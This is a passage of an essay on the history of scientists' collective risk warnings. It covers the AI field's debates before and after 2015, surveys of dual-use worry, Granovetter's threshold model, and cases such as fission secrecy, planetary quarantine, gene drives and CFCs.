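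The field did at least discuss the book. In an e-mail that September, Weizenbaum (1976) described a plan at Stanford to issue three reviews as a memo, to which he could add his comments. But his opponents were defending AI against people who said it had achieved little and people who said it might achieve too much, and Weizenbaum seemed to them to be saying both.

In 1984 Minsky and Roger Schank, another leading researcher, warned a meeting of the AAAI about a coming "AI winter", in which disappointed investors would abandon the field. By the early 2000s some researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like dreamers. An article in Skeptic from about that time reported that even AI's most ardent advocates considered the search for human-level intelligence "a total failure" so far.

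Embarrassment over these failures may have kept researchers from voicing concern about powerful machines, though this is an inference. Most of them may have had no such concern, which would have been reasonable after decades of slow progress.

### Machines too weak to trust

In the 1980s, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) warned about computers for nearly the opposite reason. The group began in 1981 as an e-mail discussion at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Two years later the Defense Department started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which paid researchers to develop AI for driverless vehicles, battle management and assistants for fighter pilots.

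CPSR's members objected that such software would be too unreliable for war, especially nuclear war, and that commanders might trust it anyway. In 1985 David Parnas, a software engineer who shared these concerns, resigned from a panel advising on President Reagan's planned missile shield. He argued that nobody could be confident the shield's software would work the first time it was needed.

A technology that people rely on can therefore be dangerous because it doesn't work. Computer scientists could also give this warning more easily after the failed promises, because they didn't have to predict any breakthrough and they knew from their own work how often programs go wrong.

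The warning did not stop the programme. The Defense Department cut much of its AI funding in the late 1980s, mainly because it was disappointed with the results. CPSR drew its members from across computing and objected to particular uses of computers, so it is only partly an exception to the AI field's silence before 2015.

### The AAAI panel

By 2008 some outsiders expected far more from AI than researchers did. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had written a best-seller predicting a "singularity", when machine intelligence would transform human life. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the AAAI, set up a panel to study the field's long-term future. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, many of them leading researchers in the field. According to instructions AAAI published, the panel was to consider the "myths and potential realities" behind people's anxieties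 and whether research guidelines would be useful.

One of the panel's three subgroups considered whether people might lose control of AI. According to Horvitz and Selman, it suggested telling the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and drawing attention to shorter-term problems instead. Some members wanted researchers to define an intelligence explosion more precisely so they could judge how likely it was. The panel also favoured more research on predicting and checking the behaviour of complex systems.

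Another subgroup was more willing to raise an alarm. It warned that criminals or hostile governments might build malicious software that used AI to learn about its victims. The members gave this warning even though they knew of no such attack. They could imagine one as a modest extension of existing programs, while an intelligence explosion required abilities that no machine had.

Horvitz and Selman contrasted the panel with the 1975 Asilomar conference. The biologists had faced an urgent, fast-moving development, whereas AI researchers described their own progress as somewhat disappointing. The programme for the field's main international conference shows that panel members presented their conclusions there in July 2009 (IJCAI, 2009).

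### What changed after 2012

Three years later, a neural network built at the University of Toronto won a contest to recognise objects in photographs. With five guesses for each picture, it missed the right answer about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up. Companies hurried to hire people who could build such networks, and Google bought the London company DeepMind in January 2014.

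The panel's co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University, explained why this mattered to researchers who did not work on vision. They had spent decades on planning and reasoning methods that relied on someone supplying a description of the surroundings. Selman said that even the robot car that won a desert race in 2005 "drove around 'blind'". Once machines could see and hear, researchers could combine perception with everything else they had developed.

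The core ideas behind neural networks dated from the mid-1980s, but they had needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. Selman noted that the field had not predicted what would happen when these became available. Simon had expected a computer to become chess champion thirty years before one did, and the panel reassured the public three years before the biggest advance in decades. Scientists who wait to warn until their technology seems powerful may get very little advance notice.

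In 2014 two advocates brought the danger to a much wider audience. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which described how machines much more intelligent than people might escape our control. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, had co-written the field's standard textbook, so colleagues could hardly say that he didn't understand AI, as they could of a philosopher. Russell argued that a machine would be dangerous if it pursued the wrong goal very competently, so he was worried by the same fact that had reassured Samuel, that machines do what we tell them.

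In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, brought AI researchers and others to the conference in Puerto Rico. An open letter followed, calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial as well as more capable. Thousands of people eventually signed it, including Russell, the founders of DeepMind and leading researchers at Google and Facebook. Horvitz, Selman and Thomas Dietterich, who had all served on the sceptical panel of 2008–09, also signed.

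Their signatures are weaker evidence of a change of mind than they may seem. The letter stressed the benefits of AI and mentioned only avoiding "potential pitfalls", and the panel had already asked for some of the same research. Many people could have signed without believing that machines might escape human control. But a document published with the letter treated loss of control as a subject for research, whereas in 2009 the panel had mainly wanted to reassure people about it.

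### Money and outside advocates

A rival explanation is that outsiders with money and fame caused the change, and that researchers became concerned when concern began to attract grants and publicity. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk both spoke about the danger in 2014 and signed the letter. Within days of its publication, Musk announced a gift of $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial.

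But outside advocates had been active for years without persuading the field. Bill Joy's 2000 essay covered intelligent robots as well as nanotechnology. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, describes meetings on the subject that he helped organise at European conferences in 2009 and 2010. The AAAI panel had found such warnings alarmist.

The advocates' main argument had not changed much either. In 2003 Bostrom had imagined a superintelligence that turned the whole earth into paperclip factories because somebody had told it to make paperclips. Wiener had made the same argument about a bottle factory, with a much less capable machine. AI researchers rejected the argument in 1960 and many took it seriously in 2015, so something about the audience or the technology must have changed.

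Eden, who had studied the subject for years and wanted people to take it seriously, reports that an American think tank called Hawking and Musk "fear-mongering luddites". He complains that critics were attacking the debate as illegitimate instead of answering the arguments. Such insults suggest that famous outsiders could provoke resistance as well as agreement.

Some researchers in the field also took up the issue before the letter and Musk's gift. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) describes a plan, which grew out of the AAAI panel, for regular studies of AI's effects over the next century. Horvitz proposed it to Stanford in early 2014, and the university accepted in June, shortly before Bostrom's book came out. Loss of control was one of the proposed topics, though Horvitz expected the harm from delaying useful AI to outweigh the concerns people had raised.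 He had been interested in the subject since before neural networks took off, so his plan is better evidence against the importance of outside money than for the importance of capability.

The best evidence that capability mattered is Selman's account of how working perception changed many researchers' minds. But he also mentions strong commercial interest "at a scale never seen before in our field". Companies were investing because the technology worked, so we can't fully separate the effect of their money from that of the results. Musk's gift is easier to separate because it came after the conference, though some attendees may have hoped for grants.

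Most likely, the new results made researchers willing to listen, and outsiders then helped them speak as a group. Someone had to organise a conference and draft a letter, and the AAAI had shown no sign of doing so. Without the results, the organisers would probably have met the same scepticism as in 2009.

By the time AI seemed powerful, its researchers belonged to a large and increasingly commercial field, and the letter did not ask anyone to stop work. Selman doubted that they could copy the biologists of 1975, who could contain a dangerous experiment or ban it. He thought AI researchers might agree to a ban on lethal autonomous drones, but that restricting the underlying technology, such as face recognition, would be much harder. In July 2015 many AI researchers signed a second open letter, which called for a ban on autonomous weapons. According to the passage Eden quotes, most AI researchers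 "have no interest in building AI weapons" anyway.

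## Why private worry stays private: careers, money and waiting for others

Scientists can worry about their work for years without saying so in public. They may think it is somebody else's job, fear for their careers, or wait for a colleague to go first. AI researchers made a collective statement in 2015 only after the Future of Life Institute had organised a conference and given them a letter to sign. It is hard to find out how common this silence is, because private concerns leave no record. Most of the evidence comes from scientists who answered questions in confidence.

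### Somebody else's job

Nathan and Hyams (2022), in *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, analysed fifteen in-depth interviews with researchers and technologists, about half of them in AI and half in biotechnology. They grouped what they heard into four themes:

- The "engineering mindset" is a preference for understanding and building things over thinking about how to govern them. One senior AI researcher found policy "boring and distressing".
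- "Self-government" covers the rules scientists make for themselves. Some interviewees thought no other kind was realistic, because only people doing the research understand it well enough.
- "Pure incentives" covers pay, funding and careers, which interviewees saw as the main influence on how researchers behave. Several said that technical work pays best and so draws talented people away from policy.
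- "Norms and persuasion" covers moral arguments, academic fashions and the effect of a prominent disaster.

Interviewees with opinions about governance often described themselves as exceptions among indifferent colleagues. A microbiologist who had moved into policy thought most scientists "keep their heads down and just do the work".

They also tended to discuss the dangers of neighbouring fields more readily than those of their own. One researcher, who had watched safety rules develop for companies that make DNA to order, was "amazed" that scientists designing new proteins had no similar rules. A computer scientist said people building human-level AI knew somebody would have to create institutions to control it, but thought this was "somebody else's job". Exceptions included a researcher on artificial life who worried directly about AI with the wrong goals.

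This pattern resembles a bias that participants noticed at Asilomar, where people judged other scientists' experiments risky and their own safe. Nathan and Hyams think the consequence is serious because a technology is easiest to change early on, before people depend on it. At that stage its creators have the most influence but are absorbed in the research, while the people who worry about it work in other fields and have little say.

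Nathan and Hyams offer two explanations for why so many interviewees felt alone in caring. The interviewees' colleagues may care more than they admit to one another, or most may be indifferent and the study happened to include the few who care. Revealing colleagues' concern could lead to a collective warning only if the first explanation is right.

Fifteen interviews are not enough to settle this question. Nathan and Hyams chose people for variety, partly through their own contacts and partly through earlier interviewees' recommendations, so we can infer little about scientists in general from the share who held a view. Seven or eight people from each field are also too few to compare AI with biotechnology. Four-fifths of the participants worked in the United States. About two-thirds were very senior or at the top of their fields, so the study is a poor guide to what doctoral students keep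 to themselves.

### Scientists who acted without speaking

A much larger survey suggests that some scientists act on their worries without colleagues noticing. In 2007 the National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) asked American life scientists about "dual-use" research, meaning research intended to do good that somebody could misuse, in this case for bioterrorism. They e-mailed 10,000 AAAS members, according to the National Academies' methods chapter, *Approach*. Only 1,570 (about 16 per cent) completed the questionnaire, and another 384 answered part of it. The survey was published in 2009.

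The National Academies' *Results of the Survey* reports that 260 of the 1,744 people who answered the question, or 15 per cent, had changed their work because of such concerns. The share was 38 per cent among those who considered their own research dual-use and 11 per cent among those who did not.

Most members of the committee that ran the survey were surprised that so many scientists had taken such steps. Attendees at a biosecurity forum in Budapest also expected far fewer. In March 2008 the organisers asked 59 of them, mostly life scientists, to guess how many American life scientists had done so. Forty-three guessed fewer than ten, and only one guessed more than 250. This was an informal show of hands, but the guesses were so low that the survey's poor response rate can't explain the difference. Even if nobody who skipped the question had taken such steps, 260 of the 10,000 scientists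 invited would still have done so.

The low response rate makes the 15 per cent figure unreliable as an estimate for all life scientists. People who worked with dangerous organisms may have been more likely to reply, but the committee couldn't check this because the AAAS had separated names from answers to protect confidentiality. The committee advised readers to treat the survey as a source of hypotheses.

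The most common change, made by 9 per cent of respondents, was to limit conversations about their research. Four per cent had dropped an experiment or project, 4 per cent had decided against working with particular people, and only 1 per cent had held back a paper.

Silence can be a sensible response to the fear of misuse. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees argued that warning the world about a destructive and easily accessible technology would lead academics to want to explore it, and that their work would help others to build it. Paul Berg's committee did not have this problem in 1974, because it was mainly worried about accidents, and describing a possible accident doesn't make it more likely. Scientists who fear deliberate misuse may therefore be quieter than equally worried scientists who fear an accident, even if speaking up would do them no harm.

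### The penalties dissenters report

Scientists who voice their worries publicly often suffer for it. *Transgenes and Transgressions* (Delborne, 2008) describes a public meeting at the University of California, Berkeley, in December 2003. Four scientists who had published research questioning the safety of agricultural biotechnology told about 500 people what had happened to them, including intimidation, lost funding, professional reprimands, smear campaigns and isolation. One of them, Arpad Pusztai, had lost his job at a Scottish research institute after announcing that genetically modified potatoes had harmed the immune systems of rats.

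Delborne focuses on Ignacio Chapela, a microbial ecologist at Berkeley. In November 2001 Chapela and his student David Quist reported in *Nature* that DNA from genetically modified crops had spread into traditional maize in Mexico, where planting such crops was banned. Nearly a hundred scientists who supported agricultural biotechnology signed a letter calling this kind of spread "both inevitable and welcome". Posts under invented names attacked the two researchers on a scientific mailing list, and journalists traced the names to a public relations firm that often worked for Monsanto, a biotechnology company. In April 2002 *Nature* published two technical critiques and withdrew its support for the paper without retracting it.

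Chapela was also applying for tenure, a permanent post. His department, his dean and all twelve outside referees who wrote letters supported him, but the university turned him down in 2003. It reversed the decision after he appealed and sued.

It is hard to say how much of this was punishment for dissent. Some critics had technical objections, and a later study that sampled maize much more widely found no modified DNA, though Chapela and Quist disputed it too. Chapela had also made enemies at Berkeley by opposing a $25 million research agreement with the drug and seed company Novartis. Delborne deliberately doesn't separate fair criticism from unfair. He also acknowledges being close to one side, since he, Quist and others founded a student group that challenged the Novartis agreement.

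But a junior scientist watching from another department couldn't have separated them either. She would have seen a colleague without tenure publish an unwelcome result and spend years fighting for his job. Anyone who warns early is especially exposed to this, because the evidence is still incomplete and critics can always find a technical reason to object. In 1973 a reviewer made such an objection and persuaded Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to delete a one-sentence warning.

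We can't estimate from Delborne's cases how often dissent is punished, because the organisers chose the four speakers because they had run into trouble. That selection left out scientists who spoke up without consequences and those who decided to keep quiet. A fair estimate would require comparing the careers of dissenters with those of similar colleagues who said nothing.

### Waiting for others to speak

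Chapela thought he had fared better than other dissenters partly because he had allies in campaign groups. Colleagues can give the same protection, since fifty scientists are harder to isolate than one. The risk of speaking out therefore depends on how many others have already spoken. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled such situations mathematically, using riots as his main example. He also used strikes, where one would expect teachers without tenure to wait for more colleagues to join than tenured teachers would.

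*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before she does. At that point, the benefits of acting begin, in her view, to outweigh the drawbacks. Someone with a threshold of 0 will speak up even if nobody else has.

A field of 100 scientists could have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, where a scientist's threshold is the number of colleagues who must give a warning before that scientist will. The scientist with threshold 0 would speak first. The one with threshold 1 would then join in, which makes two, so the one with threshold 2 would follow. This would continue until all 100 had spoken.

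If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first scientist still speaks, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two others to speak. This field appears to contain a lone crank, while the original appeared unanimous, even though they differ only in that one threshold.

More generally, let F(x) be the share of the field with thresholds of x or less, and let r(t) be the share who have spoken by time t. Those who will have spoken by the next step are the people whose thresholds have been reached, so

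r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

The process stops when F(r) = r. In the first field, F(0.01) is 0.02, so a second person joins. In the altered field, F(0.01) is 0.01, so the process stops with one speaker.

The same sensitivity appears when thresholds aren't evenly spaced. Granovetter also tried a bell-shaped distribution with an average threshold of 25. When the standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ, rises past about 12.2, the number who eventually act jumps from about six to nearly all 100. A survey of a field's average worry could miss this.

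Granovetter's threshold model also complicates comparisons between fields. Suppose that scientists in general have evenly spread thresholds, and that each field is a random sample of 100 of them. His calculation then gives a 37 per cent chance that a field contains nobody willing to go first, and a 14 per cent chance that it contains one such person but nobody willing to go second. By chance alone, about half of all fields would therefore produce at most one speaker, while others would produce many. If scientists behave like this, chance may explain some of the difference between molecular biologists and network engineers in the 1970s.

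Real people behave less mechanically than those in the model, and this may make fields more predictable. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited the model and found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make the outcome less sensitive to small differences in the group. In the altered field, for example, one person speaking on impulse would be enough to restart the process.

### Famous names and joint letters

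Organisers can restart it deliberately. Granovetter allows some people to have more influence than others, and in his example friends count twice as much as strangers. An eminent scientist might also count for more, even among colleagues who have never met her. The table applies this idea and the idea of a joint letter to the altered field.

| What happens in the altered field | Number who finally speak |
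|---|---|
| The scientist with threshold 0 speaks alone | 1 |
| She is eminent, and everyone counts her as two people | 100 |
| She and the two scientists with threshold 2 publish a joint letter | 100 |

The joint letter works because each of the two hesitant signatories knows that two other names will appear beside hers. Nobody has to change her mind about the danger or become braver. The signatories of 1974 may have helped their colleagues both by being well known and by publishing together.

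But a joint letter is weaker evidence of what each signatory believes. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, after personally approaching hundreds of researchers and others in the industry. For *Why They're Worried*, a student paper at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) contacted 143 people, mostly early signatories, and heard from 37. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". Employees of AI companies have also used joint letters, and their signatures may not show what each of them believes either.

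The model is also a reason to be cautious about widely signed warnings. If all 100 scientists in the first field sign one, 99 of them would have stayed silent on their own. The warning can look like a strong consensus even if many of them had only mild concerns. The same process could produce a mistaken warning, or a statement that the research is safe.

### Agreement nobody can see

People may also wait because they don't know that others agree with them. Granovetter calls this "pluralistic ignorance", a term he borrows from the sociologist Robert Merton. A confidential survey can show people that others agree without asking anyone to speak up first. It won't change what people do if they are waiting for colleagues to take a public risk, but it may help those who only want to know that they aren't alone.

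*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP) about their own opinions and asked them to guess how many colleagues shared them. About 67 per cent agreed that most research in the field was of dubious scientific value, 19 percentage points more than respondents had guessed on average. Critics who underestimate how many colleagues agree with them could keep quiet as a result.

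The survey found little hidden worry on other questions. About 58 per cent thought that artificial general intelligence should be an important concern for the field, and respondents correctly guessed that opinion was divided. They underestimated how many of their colleagues considered the field's effect on the world positive, which 89 per cent did. A survey could therefore show worried scientists that fewer colleagues share their worry than they thought. The sample was also small, at 327 people, or about 5 per cent of the researchers Michael and colleagues wanted to reach.

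More recently, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, who were anonymous by default, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty said that one of the most severe and urgent risks of AI was the automation of AI research, in which AI systems take over the work of developing better ones. But Field and colleagues had recruited many of them through papers on the subject or through professional contacts, some made at a training programme in AI safety. Their anonymity also does not prove that they would have been afraid to say the same in public.

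### Testing the model on scientists

The threshold model fits what we know about scientists' silence, but so do simpler explanations. Granovetter discusses people who all put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain. They may seem to be copying one another when they are only reacting to the rain. The critics of pathogen research who spoke out together in July 2014 may likewise have been reacting to the same laboratory accidents.

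One way to tell the difference is to record the order in which people act. Granovetter describes a test by David Dozier that used data from 23 Korean villages on the month each woman first adopted family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to estimate how thresholds depended on women's circumstances, then predicted adoption in the other five. The model did far better than standard methods when those circumstances explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse when they explained less. Even the good results should be read with caution, because some of the circumstances could not have been measured before the women made their decisions.

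Researchers could do something similar with an open letter by asking scientists in confidence how many colleagues would have to sign before they did, and then recording when each one signed. The published order of names isn't enough, because organisers often collect the first signatures privately. An experiment would be more convincing. The organisers could tell some scientists, chosen at random, that ten colleagues had signed and tell others, once it was true, that a hundred had. To rule out the effect of news in between, they could instead show everyone the same list on the same day but tell only half of them the total. If the number of signatures made no difference to who signed, Granovetter's model would be of little use for explaining why scientists stay silent.

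## How well the predictors fit other fields

Without an experiment like that, the best check on the predictors is to try them on more fields. The predictors were drawn from five histories, so they were bound to fit those reasonably well. Nuclear fission, the contamination of other planets, gene drives and chlorofluorocarbons are a better test because the predictors were not drawn from them.

### Nuclear fission, 1939–1940

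A neutron that strikes a uranium nucleus can split it. If each split releases enough new neutrons, they will split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which can power a reactor or a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began to worry about chain reactions in 1933, before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one.

In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart uses letters and interviews to reconstruct Szilard's attempts to keep the research secret. In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected he had patented the idea for money.

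News of fission reached New York in January 1939. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard's plea for secrecy with "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

In March Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay the Columbia group's papers. Szilard and his friends then proposed that physicists outside the dictatorships keep submitting papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts.

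Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to join. Joliot believed in open science, and his group strongly doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact. As far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting it. They feared losing the credit and the money to develop nuclear power. An inaccurate news report had also led them to think that the important facts were already leaking in America. On 22 April they published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

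A year later American physicists did censor themselves. The government's uranium committee had left secrecy up to them. In June 1940 Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley published work that was a step toward plutonium without seeing its connection to fission, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, a member of a National Research Council committee, asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before publication. He would circulate the sensitive ones to a few researchers and expected to publish them eventually with their original dates. Within weeks his committee controlled what American journals printed on the subject. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's official history, describes the arrangement as "a purely voluntary one".

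The technology and many of the people were the same as in 1939, so this case offers a rare chance to see what else had changed. German troops were overrunning France, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Breit also had the backing of a national body, and his promise of later publication addressed the worry about credit. But the physicists gave no public warning. A warning might have shown German scientists where to look.

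### Other planets, 1957–1958

When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, Joshua Lederberg, the geneticist who later opposed the Asilomar statement, was working in Australia. On his way home he dined in Calcutta with the biologist J. B. S. Haldane on the night of a lunar eclipse. He recalled in his *Memo on Initial Interest in Planetary Quarantine* (1976) that some guests were almost gleeful at the thought of a Soviet rocket heading for the moon that night. The evening made him think hard about how far politics would outweigh science in the space programme.

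That December he warned in a one-page memo, *Lunar Biology?* (1957), that a spacecraft crashing on the moon might scatter bacterial spores from Earth. If scientists later found spores there, they could not tell whether the spores had traveled between worlds naturally or arrived on the spacecraft. In *Moondust* (1958), Lederberg and the biophysicist Dean Cowie added that people could already crash a rocket on the moon but could not yet bring back a sample, so they could spoil the evidence long before they could study it. Lederberg also feared that a returning spacecraft might carry an organism to which people had no immunity, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Launching a New Science*.

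Consolazio (1958), an official at the National Science Foundation, suggested that the microbiologists' society, rather than Lederberg alone, should write to the authorities. Lederberg's letters persuaded the National Academy of Sciences to issue a statement of concern in February 1958. An international committee met in May and recommended sterilising any spacecraft that might land on Mars. NASA's *When Biospheres Collide* (2015) traces the concern back to a 1956 congress of the International Astronautical Federation.

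In an interview for Wolfe's *Joshua Lederberg* (2000), Lederberg estimated that 90 per cent of the people he had talked to supported him, though he admitted they were a somewhat selective group. He could remember only two determined opponents. One was Abelson, whose paper had caused the protests in 1940, and who disliked the space programme so much that he didn't want anyone to improve it.

Lederberg asked for clean spacecraft, not fewer launches. NASA did not exist until that October, and he thought this timing gave the Academy "a remarkable degree of influence" over early policy. He also had something to gain. The National Library of Medicine credits him with winning biologists a place in the space programme and a share of its research money.

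### Gene drives, 2014–2015

An animal normally passes a given version of a gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it. Nearly all the offspring then inherit the drive, so it can spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals that carry it. Scientists hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that transmit malaria.

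Austin Burt of Imperial College London proposed this type of gene drive in 2003, but the cutting enzymes were very hard to aim at new targets. In Scientific American's *Can Scientists Convince the Public to Accept CRISPR and Gene Drives?*, Burt says the idea was then so speculative that talking to the public "didn't seem worth taking up people's time". His explanation is unusually direct evidence that scientists say less about a technology when it seems weak.

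CRISPR, a gene-editing system that researchers can aim at almost any DNA sequence, removed the obstacle. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at Harvard, was the first to see this. According to Harvard Magazine's *What is a gene drive?* (2016), he told Burt and his own adviser, George Church, and they began to develop safety protocols before doing any experiments.

Esvelt, Smidler and colleagues published *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations* (2014) before anyone had built a CRISPR gene drive. They pointed out that some published designs could drive a species to extinction and that hardly anyone had studied the ecological effects outside mosquitoes. They had consulted environmental organisations, and Brookings' *RNA guided gene drives* traces the discussions to a workshop on the ecological effects of synthetic biology.

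Esvelt's group then showed that a gene drive worked in yeast, and a group in San Diego built one in fruit flies. In the interview *A single escaped organism is all it'll take…*, Esvelt says that the San Diego group contained its flies carefully but that its manuscript, meant as a guide for other laboratories, did not mention safeguards. The group added them after his team got in touch.

The two groups then organised a joint statement, *Safeguarding gene drive experiments in the laboratory* (Akbari, Bellen and colleagues, 2015), which recommended that experimenters use at least two strict forms of confinement whenever possible. For example, they might work where the species can't survive outdoors and also keep the two halves of the drive on separate pieces of DNA. The 26 authors included people from every major group known to be working on gene drives, according to the Wyss Institute's *Safeguarding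 Gene Drives*.

Scientists seem to have complied, at least according to their papers. *A CRISPR-Cas9 Gene Drive System Targeting Female Reproduction in the Malaria Mosquito* reports that the insectary at Imperial College met the guidelines. A later study from the same college, *A male-drive female-sterile system for the self-limited control of the malaria mosquito*, repeats the sentence almost word for word and still calls the 2015 statement "recent".

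Esvelt had less success in 2016, when he went further and asked competing scientists to publish their plans before starting experiments. An officer of the Gates Foundation, which funded both Esvelt and a large gene drive project, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't sure it was practical to put every idea to "some kind of Web vote" (*Meet the Moralist Policing Gene Drives, a Technology That Messes with Evolution*, 2016).

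### Chlorofluorocarbons, 1974

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans because they don't burn, aren't poisonous and hardly react with anything. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that this stability was dangerous. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom then destroys ozone in two steps:

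Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom emerges unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone shields life on Earth from ultraviolet light.

Molina and Rowland studied what happened to CFCs in the air and had no part in making them. An industrial chemist could establish that CFCs were neither toxic nor flammable without knowing anything about the stratosphere. Molina and Rowland's warning that CFCs would damage the ozone layer was early and correct, but the manufacturers disputed it for years and kept making them. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to limit production in 1987.

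### Nine fields in one table

No source supplies the codes in the table below. They are this reference's own judgements, and someone who knows the cases well could reasonably change several of them. Each code describes the field on the date given, which is that of its best-known collective warning or restraint, or of the first public warning if the field did not act as a group before serious harm. A "yes" means the following:

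- Outside contact: people who don't make the technology, such as those who study its effects, helped to raise the danger.
- Own disaster: the field had seen harm or a near miss that it blamed on work like its own.
- Scrutiny: the press, legislators, courts or funders were paying attention that could lead to outside control.
- Power: leading members believed the technology could do serious harm within about ten years.
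- Young field: its leaders could have met in one room, and little business depended on the technology.
- Little to lose: those who warned, or were best placed to, risked neither their careers nor much of their own research.

"Mixed" means that only part of the rule applies or that there is good evidence on both sides.

| Field and date | Outside contact | Own disaster | Scrutiny | Power | Young field | Little to lose | What the field did |
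|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, July 1974 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Mixed | Warning and restraint |
| Computer networks, December 1973 | Mixed | Mixed | No | No | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Nanoparticles, July 2004 | Yes | No | Yes | Mixed | Mixed | Yes | Warning |
| Gain-of-function research, July 2014 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Warning |
| Artificial intelligence, January 2015 | Yes | No | Mixed | Mixed | No | Yes | Mild warning |
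| Nuclear fission, June 1940 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Mixed | Restraint |
| Other planets, February 1958 | Yes | No | No | Mixed | Yes | Yes | Warning |
| Gene drives, 2015 | Yes | No | Mixed | Yes | Yes | Mixed | Warning and restraint |
| CFCs, June 1974 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Neither |

The power predictor is a mixed fit for other planets because the harm Lederberg described was mainly to science. The scrutiny predictor is a mixed fit for gene drives because the National Academy of Sciences had already agreed to recommend rules. Esvelt was also considering how outsiders would react. In *Rules for Sculpting Ecosystems*, he expects an accidental release to do more damage to public trust than to ecosystems.

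### What the warnings had in common

A field doesn't need a disaster of its own before it warns about its risks. Of the six fields that warned, only gain-of-function research had one, and even there researchers had publicly criticised the work before the accidents of 2014. A disaster may still matter to a field that has ignored other warnings, as the 1988 worm did to network engineers.

Outside scrutiny isn't necessary either, because the molecular biologists of 1974 and the scientists worried about contaminating other planets raised the risks without it. Politicians and the public paid a great deal of attention to space after Sputnik, but they demanded faster progress rather than more caution.

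Fields also warned when they were large and established, as the AI researchers and the critics of pathogen research did. But the three fields that restrained themselves on the dates in the table were all young, and all had a technology that leading members thought powerful. This fits the earlier suggestion that a field acts together most easily when it is young and its technique has just begun to work. The 2012 pause by flu researchers is a partial exception. Virology was an old field, but few laboratories did the riskiest experiments.

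No field that gave a warning clearly lacked outside contact, perceived power or people with little to lose, but none of the three is enough alone. Network engineers had little to lose in 1973, but they gave no collective warning. Atmospheric scientists warned the CFC makers, who didn't believe their product could do such harm. The fission physicists believed in the danger but had no outside contact, though they also had a special reason not to warn the public. In the table, every field with outside contact and at least some perceived power gave a warning, and no other field did. Outside contact combined with having little to lose fits nearly as well, and the only doubtful case is computer networks, where outside contact was mixed.

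These results are weaker evidence than they look. Scientists who study a technology's effects count as close to the field. When they give the warning themselves, as most of the Cambridge Working Group did, the same people supply both the predictor and the outcome. The table also contains 11 mixed codes, which could be resolved as yes or no in 2¹¹ = 2,048 ways.

The finding on perceived power depends on how nanoparticles are coded. Their code is "mixed" because engineers mostly saw no substantial risk, while toxicologists did. If the engineers' opinion should decide, the code becomes "no", and perceived power is no longer necessary for a field to warn. Nanoparticles then also have the same codes as CFCs on outside contact and perceived power, although only one of the two fields warned.

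The pattern fits all nine fields again if it requires outside contact and either perceived power or outside scrutiny, since nanotechnology had plenty of scrutiny and the CFC makers had little. But a rule is easy to fit to nine cases when one can change it after seeing the exception, so this one would be more convincing if it correctly predicted a tenth case.

### Borrowing Hiroshima

Eight of the nine dates fall after August 1945, so scientists in those fields could learn from a disaster in another field. The memory of Hiroshima might have made them more willing to believe that their own research could get out of control.

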